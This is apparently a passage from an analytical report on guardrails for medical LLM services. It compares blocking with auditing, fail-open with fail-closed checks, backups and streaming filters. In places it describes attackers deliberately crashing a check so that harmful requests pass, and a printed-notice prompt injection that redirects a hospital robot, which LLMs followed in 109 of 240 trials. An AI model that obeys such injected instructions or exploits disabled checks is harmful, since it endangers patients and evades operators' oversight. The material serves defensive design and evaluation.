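With the same values and a review that averts 60% of the harm, the threshold is 139C. The "never" in the table also no longer applies. Even if the review averts 95% of the harm, adding a block is worthwhile when a harmful answer is more than about 1,100 times as bad as a wrongful block. That ratio is plausible for weapons knowledge.

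An operator who already blocks outputs can also consider adding a later review. Ten harmful answers in a million get past the runtime check, and a review would prevent harm equivalent to six of them. The review is worth adding if preventing that harm is worth more than the cost of reviewing a million exchanges. The estimate of six is probably optimistic, because similar software in the review may miss the same answers. However, the LLM judge in the Ash audit caught 80 genuine cases that the runtime classifier had missed, which is somewhat reassuring.

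### Net benefit in medicine

Doctors face a similar trade-off when they use a test to decide whom to treat. In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed judging such tests by their net benefit. Suppose a patient would accept nine unnecessary biopsies for the sake of finding one cancer. That patient should have a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%, and each unnecessary biopsy counts for one ninth as much as a cancer found. In general, if $p_t$ is the probability at which someone would be indifferent between treatment and no treatment,

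$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients.

For a guardrail, the true positives are the harmful exchanges it stops, the false positives are the wrongful blocks, and the weight $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is $C/H$. Dividing the earlier comparison by $H$ and rearranging it shows that blocking is better than auditing if

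$$\pi(1-m) - (1-\pi)f\,\frac{C}{H} > \pi q - \frac{R}{H}.$$

The left side is the net benefit of the check and the right side is the net benefit of the audit, both measured in harmful answers prevented per exchange. In the example, the check stops 90 harmful answers per million exchanges and makes 5,000 wrongful blocks. If a harmful answer is 200 times as bad as a wrongful block, the wrongful blocks cancel out 25 of the 90, so the check has a net benefit of 65, against 60 for the audit. If a harmful answer is 100 times as bad, they cancel out 50, and the check's net benefit is 40, against 60 for the audit.

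This version is more practical because nobody has to assign a value to an injury or a missing answer. An operator only has to decide how many wrongful blocks it would accept to stop one harmful answer. This number was 50 in the MedHarm comparison. Vickers and Elkin recommended plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, since patients differ in what they would accept, and a hospital could do the same. If some of its staff would accept 10 wrongful blocks and others 40, they would all favour auditing in this example, so they wouldn't need to agree on a number.

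### What the comparison leaves out

In the biopsy example, the same patient may benefit from the test or be harmed by its errors. The same is roughly true when a guardrail protects the users of a health assistant from wrong doses. But when a guardrail is meant to block help with weapons, the parent or the toxicologist loses an answer so that other people are safer. The total number of wrongful blocks also doesn't show how they are distributed. Five thousand could mean one each for 5,000 people, or 100 each for 50 toxicologists, who would have good reason to object.

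The operator suffers little of either harm directly, and it may weigh them differently from the public. Mint reports that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. A parent who is wrongly denied an answer, by contrast, may never learn of the mistake, and would find it hard to prove that the missing answer caused an injury. This difference in legal risk gives operators a reason to block too much, but wanting to keep customers gives them a reason to block less.

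Catastrophes are even harder to include, because $H$ then depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Say an attack would be 10 million times as bad as a wrongful block. If one delivered recipe in 1,000 leads to an attack, $H$ is 10,000C and the operator should clearly block. If one in a million does, $H$ is 10C, and the operator should not block at a 0.5% rate of wrongful blocks. Even after 100,000 delivered recipes and no attack, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 by the rule of three, which would make $H$ 300C.

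An average also treats one attack that kills thousands as no worse than thousands of accidents that kill one person each. Many people would give up more to prevent the attack, since a society can recover from scattered accidents more easily. For weapons knowledge, it therefore seems more sensible to set the highest miss rate the operator will tolerate and then minimize wrongful blocks, as in Ray's frontier, than to rely on an estimate of $H$. Wrong doses are common enough to count, so the average is a reasonable guide for them.

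Finally, the formula treats its inputs as fixed, but users respond to both designs. Blocked users rephrase or leave, which changes the check's error rates. Banned users come back, as the user in the chikungunya case did within days, and that lowers $q$. Some users switch to another company's model, and then a block or ban averts less harm than the operator would estimate from its own records. Auditing may also make honest users more guarded. Some may not mention suicidal thoughts if they know that staff read flagged conversations and sometimes call the police. The formula has no term for the harm this would do to people whom no reviewer ever flags.

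It also has no term for what the operator learns. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the findings to improve its runtime classifiers and probes. A review that prevents no immediate harm can still reduce future misses and wrongful blocks. An operator who blocks outputs without keeping records loses this benefit.

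## What should happen when the check itself fails

Sometimes a runtime check returns no verdict because its server is down, it takes too long, or its reply makes no sense. The operator's software must then either deliver the answer or withhold it. Operators make this choice in advance, often without noticing, by accepting a vendor's default.

### Two meanings of "fail-open"

In the strict sense, a fail-open check blocks harmful exchanges while it works and lets everything through when it fails. Some writers also use the term for log-only monitoring, which never blocks anything. A single product can offer both. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* described the filter for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The filter normally blocked content above a chosen severity, but if it was down or too slow, the request went through unfiltered. Customers with Microsoft's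 approval could instead choose "annotate only", which labelled harmful content without blocking it.

| Design | If the check flags an exchange | If the check breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking, fail-closed | The user gets no answer | The user gets no answer |
| Blocking, fail-open | The user gets no answer | The user gets an unchecked answer |
| Log-only monitoring | The user gets the answer and the operator gets an alert | The user gets the answer and the operator gets no alert |

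A hospital that confuses the two meanings could believe it has bought a filter that rarely lets a bad output through, when it has bought no filter. Users never notice when log-only monitoring breaks down. The danger is that nobody else notices either, and the operator never goes back to check the exchanges the monitor missed.

*Rolling Out AI Gateway Guardrails* (Lin, 2026), a guide to a commercial product, recommends running a new guardrail in log-only mode first, to see its false positives and delays before it can block anyone. Lin adds that operators should decide before launch what happens if a remote moderation service fails.

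### How a check fails

PolicyGuard (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) reads what developers type to a coding assistant and blocks messages containing passwords, personal data or business secrets before they reach the assistant's model. The check is an LLM that follows a written policy. The system fails closed in most of the ways a check can break. It blocks a message if the LLM takes more than ten seconds, if a network or login error prevents a reply, or if the reply is unreadable or contains a verdict the system doesn't recognize.

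In tests of the check, half the runs finished within 0.67 seconds and 95% within 2.4 seconds, so a ten-second limit gives nearly all of them time to finish. With a limit of 2.4 seconds, about 5% of messages would time out. Failing closed would block more legitimate messages because of these timeouts than because of the check's false positives, which occurred at a rate of 3.0%. A short time limit can therefore block as many legitimate messages as a low operating threshold.

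About 10% of the LLM's replies were not in the format the software expected, so the software had to extract the verdict another way. If it had instead blocked every message that got such a reply, and legitimate messages had got them at the same rate as other messages, the rate of wrongful blocks would have risen from 3% to about 13%. Two of the three other models that Park and colleagues tried used the right format every time, but they caught fewer of the sensitive messages.

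A checking model can also refuse to judge. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested a monitor that uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious actions and asks Claude Sonnet 5.5 to judge each one before it runs. They replayed 149 recorded runs by office agents, 81 of them unsafe. The model provider's safeguards rejected 15 of the monitor's 347 requests, or 4.3%, apparently because the records contained harmful material. They rejected one request because of the word "silently" in a task that asked for screenshots every few seconds.

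Zhang, Yang and Xu counted a refusal as a detection because 14 of the 15 refusals came from unsafe runs. The monitor detected 72.8% of the unsafe runs, but the figure could be as low as 55.6% if refusals were not counted.

A refusal would be much weaker evidence of harm in a live service. In this test, refusals occurred in 17% of the unsafe runs and 1.5% of the safe ones. At those rates, if one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, only about one refusal in 850 would come from a harmful exchange. The 1.5% is rough because it represents a single safe run. But the problem could be serious in healthcare, where a content filter has already cut short an LLM's scoring of mental-health transcripts. A checking model may most often decline to judge conversations about suicide or poisoning.

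Failures that produce no error are the hardest to handle. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues faults in gateways, the software that passes requests from an application to several LLM providers. In one case, two requests in the same conversation overlapped, and the record of one overwrote that of the other. Part of the conversation disappeared, but every request returned a success code.

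A guardrail behind such a gateway might judge the parent's question about paracetamol without the earlier message that mentioned a child. It would return a correctly formatted verdict on time, so neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed rule would apply. An operator can find some of these faults by regularly sending test conversations with known correct verdicts.

### The case for failing closed

Park and colleagues block on every error because they consider a leak far worse than a delay. Once a password has left the company, nobody can be sure of getting it back, whereas a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". That is reasonable for their users, who can usually wait a few minutes or write the code themselves.

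Failing closed also makes faults easier to notice. Pandey and Singh distinguish silent failures from loud ones, which set off ordinary alarms, and argue that loud failures get fixed because someone sees them. Users will complain within minutes if a broken guardrail blocks every answer, but they have no reason to complain if it lets every answer through.

A fail-open fault can be easy to miss. When Azure's filter did not run, the response still carried the normal success code, and the only sign of the fault was an error message inside the response. Microsoft advised customers to check for that message. A customer whose software ignored it could have gone without a filter for weeks.

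A customer can make a fail-open service fail closed if its software looks for the message that the check failed and then withholds the answer. Making a fail-closed service fail open is harder, because the vendor has withheld the answer and the customer has nothing to deliver.

### The case for failing open

When a guardrail fails, some LLM services should block all answers and others should release them unchecked. Releasing them, or failing open, makes sense where losing the answer is dangerous, as it can be in medicine. A nurse adjusting an infusion can't always wait for an engineer to restart the guardrail. In that case Park and colleagues' reasoning supports failing open, since the injury from a delay may be irreversible and the unchecked answer is very probably harmless.

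If the check fails open, the LLM can still refuse harmful requests by itself, so how much protection remains depends on the LLM. Going by the MedHarm results, a hospital that uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would lose little protection in an outage, but one that uses the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B would lose most of it.

Hospital staff already need another way to get urgent answers, such as a printed dosing guide or a pharmacist on call, because the LLM, like the check, will sometimes be unavailable. If that alternative works well, failing closed does much less damage, which is a good objection to failing open even in a hospital. The argument for failing open is strongest for people like the parent, who may have no alternative ready.

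The case for letting outputs through unchecked is also weaker for actions than for answers. If an assistant writes doses into charts and its check breaks, staff can enter the doses by hand. If the assistant keeps writing unchecked, a wrong dose could go unnoticed until someone gives the drug.

### Counting the cost of an outage

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 requests a day and its check is available 99.9% of the time. If the failures are unrelated to what people ask, about 1,000 requests a day arrive while the check is down. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, an average of 0.1 of those 1,000 are harmful. Blocking all of them (failing closed) therefore denies almost 1,000 legitimate requests a day to stop about one harmful request every ten days.

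Let $\varphi$ be the share of harmful exchanges among those that meet a broken check. As before, $H$ is the harm done by a harmful answer and $C$ the cost of a wrongful block. Failing closed is better if

$$\varphi H > (1-\varphi)C, \quad\text{or}\quad H > \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\,C.$$

With $\varphi$ at one in 10,000, blocking every answer when the check fails is justified only if a harmful answer is 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful block. With a working check, blocking flagged answers requires a much lower ratio, which was 56 in the earlier comparison when a later review could prevent nothing. An operator who puts $H$ at 1,000C should block flagged answers while the check works and deliver everything when it breaks. These policies are consistent because a random breakdown, unlike a flag, is not evidence of harm.

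The operator can also run the check on the 1,000 stored exchanges once the check is working again. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly flag about five of them, which a person could read in an hour or so. If this late check prevents 60% of the harm, $H$ has to exceed about 25,000C before failing closed is the better choice.

The calculation uses only the total length of outages, but how they are distributed also matters to users. At 99.9% availability, one request in 1,000 could fail at random, and retrying would nearly always work. The same figure could also describe a single outage of almost nine hours a year. Failing closed would then deny about 365,000 requests in a row, and each denial would harm the user more because waiting a minute would not help.

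Automatic retries can make a short outage worse. Pandey and Singh describe a test in which a provider briefly returned an error to 100 agents running at once. All of them retried at the same fixed interval and overloaded the provider each time, so 25% of the requests failed permanently. If each agent waits a random time before retrying, the retries are spread out and are much less likely to overload the provider.

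### When someone causes the failure

The calculation changes if an attacker can make the check fail, because harmful requests are then far more common among the failures than in ordinary traffic.

In the example, the service receives 100 harmful requests a day. Suppose everyone who sends one can make the check fail on it. Failing open would then let all 100 through, while failing closed would still deny only about 1,000 legitimate requests. Failing closed is justified in this case if a harmful answer is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful block, compared with 9,999 times before. If only one in ten of these people can cause a failure, a harmful answer must be about 100 times as bad. An operator who doesn't know whether attackers can make the check fail can't choose between failing open and failing closed from the check's availability alone.

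Failing closed has its own weakness, because an attacker who wants to stop a service, such as a clinic's assistant, only has to disable its guardrail. *Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), an untested design for protecting LLMs, lists attacks that drive up a service's costs and delays among its threats. If an attacker overloads the check for an hour and the service fails closed, about 42,000 requests go unanswered, of which around four are harmful.

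One way to limit both problems is to decide based on how widely the check is failing. If it fails on one message but works for everyone else, something in that message may have caused the failure, and withholding the answer affects only one user. If it fails for everyone, nearly all the people affected have ordinary questions, so the case for delivering answers is stronger.

A checking model that refuses to judge usually causes the first kind of failure, and Zhang, Yang and Xu recommend failing closed when it happens. That is sensible when an agent is about to delete files, but when a distressed person is writing to a health assistant, it would be better to ask a second model for a verdict before failing closed.

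### Backup checks and emergency actions

A second, simpler check can take over when the main one breaks. Park and colleagues ran the same written policy on four models, and one of them, Ministral 8B, caught 89.7% of the sensitive messages and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the legitimate ones. If a health service had a backup with those error rates, it would wrongly block about 63 of the 1,000 requests that arrive while the main check is broken, instead of almost all of them, and still stop most of the rare harmful ones.

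This backup would be better than failing open if a harmful answer were more than about 700 times as bad as a wrongful block. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught slightly fewer sensitive messages, 86.4%, but wrongly blocked only 1.8% of the legitimate ones, which lowers that threshold to about 210. Where harm is rare, a backup should therefore have few false positives, even if it misses a little more. A crude list of forbidden words, like the text patterns in *StepShield*, could flag so many legitimate requests that it would be worse than no backup.

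A backup helps only if it keeps working when the main check fails. If two checks are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down for about one request a day in the example. If half of the main check's failures also affect the backup, that rises to about 500 requests a day. Pandey and Singh warn that controls such as retry rules and usage limits tend to fail when the LLM provider is already in trouble, which is when operators need them. Park and colleagues ran all four of their models on Amazon Bedrock, a service for hosting LLMs, so a fault there could have stopped both the main check and any backup chosen from the four. An operator would do better to run the backup on its own hardware.

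The operator can also fail closed only for requests that fall under a list of serious dangers. Suppose the list covers 1% of requests, and these include 90% of the harmful ones. Of the 1,000 requests for which the check fails, the service would then block ten and still stop 0.09 of the 0.1 harmful requests expected. Blocking these ten is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than about 110 times as bad as a wrongful block, compared with 9,999 times for blocking all 1,000.

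When a classifier fails, operators usually can't sort requests by subject, so they have to decide what to allow using facts that simple software can establish, such as which tool an agent is trying to use. A hospital's software could let an agent read a chart during an outage but stop it from changing a dose or emailing a record. Questions typed into a chat window provide far fewer such facts, so operators could send them to a less capable model until the classifier recovers, much as Anthropic does with flagged questions.

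Stopping a robot completely can be dangerous, so some actions should remain possible when the gate refuses everything else. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot taking medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice saying that all packages should go to Station 103. The LLM that plans the route may treat the notice as an instruction. AuthGuard-R compares each proposed action with a mission signed by an authorised person, and it rejects the new destination because a notice can't change the mission. A separate gate checks that the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both gates approve the action.

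In 240 trials, two LLMs followed a false instruction of this kind 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected the resulting action every time. The system fails closed, but Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that their proofs do not cover floods of network traffic, power cuts or other attacks that disable the gate. They also list repeated false warnings as an attack, since these can keep a robot stopped without making it do anything unsafe. A stopped robot may still delay a patient's medicine.

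The design includes an emergency controller that the LLM cannot influence. Such a controller could keep a few actions, such as halting, moving out of a doorway or calling a member of staff, available whatever state the gates are in. These actions must be few and almost always harmless, because nothing will check them.

A health assistant can follow the same principle by showing text that a clinician has approved in advance. The poison-centre advice suggested earlier for block messages needs no guardrail, and if the app stores it on the phone, the parent can still read it when both the LLM and the check are down. A hospital could let a named clinician on its staff ask for the unchecked answer. It would show the answer with a clear warning and put it at the top of the next day's review.

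### What commercial filters do

Vendors also sell filters that deliberately release text before they finish checking it. The result can look like a failure to the user, even though the filter is working as designed.

By default, Azure buffers text, checks it and releases it in chunks. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which shows each token immediately and checks the text in the background. Microsoft's *Content streaming* promises a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, after which the stream stops. By then the user may have read about 170 words. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the message that ends the stream refers to almost 1,000 characters that the service has already sent.

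Azure does not remove that text from the screen. Microsoft recommends that the customer's app remove it, so the customer has to write code to do it. Removing the text may stop someone from copying a long set of instructions, but it can't stop them from remembering a number.

Many useful medical answers are shorter than 1,000 characters, and a wrong dose for a toddler easily fits in one sentence. The user could read an answer that short in full before the filter responds. If the app does nothing with the late signal, the filter amounts to log-only monitoring.

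Microsoft (2023) at first offered the asynchronous filter only to approved customers because users might see harmful text, but by April 2026 it was available to everyone. Microsoft still recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as creative writing and internal programming tools. A health assistant for patients belongs in the first group.

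The service also reports how much of the text it has checked so far. An app could show unchecked text in grey, so that a nurse would know to wait a moment before acting on a dose. This would keep most of the speed but rely on people noticing the colour.

Amazon Bedrock has a similar pair of modes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds back one or more chunks of text until the guardrail has scanned them, which adds some delay but improves accuracy. In the asynchronous mode, the text streams while the guardrail evaluates it.

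In synchronous mode, a service holds every chunk of output until the filter has checked it, but it can still release them all if the filter crashes and returns no verdict. A hospital can find out whether its own service does this by switching off the filter on a test system, asking a few questions and seeing what appears on the screen.
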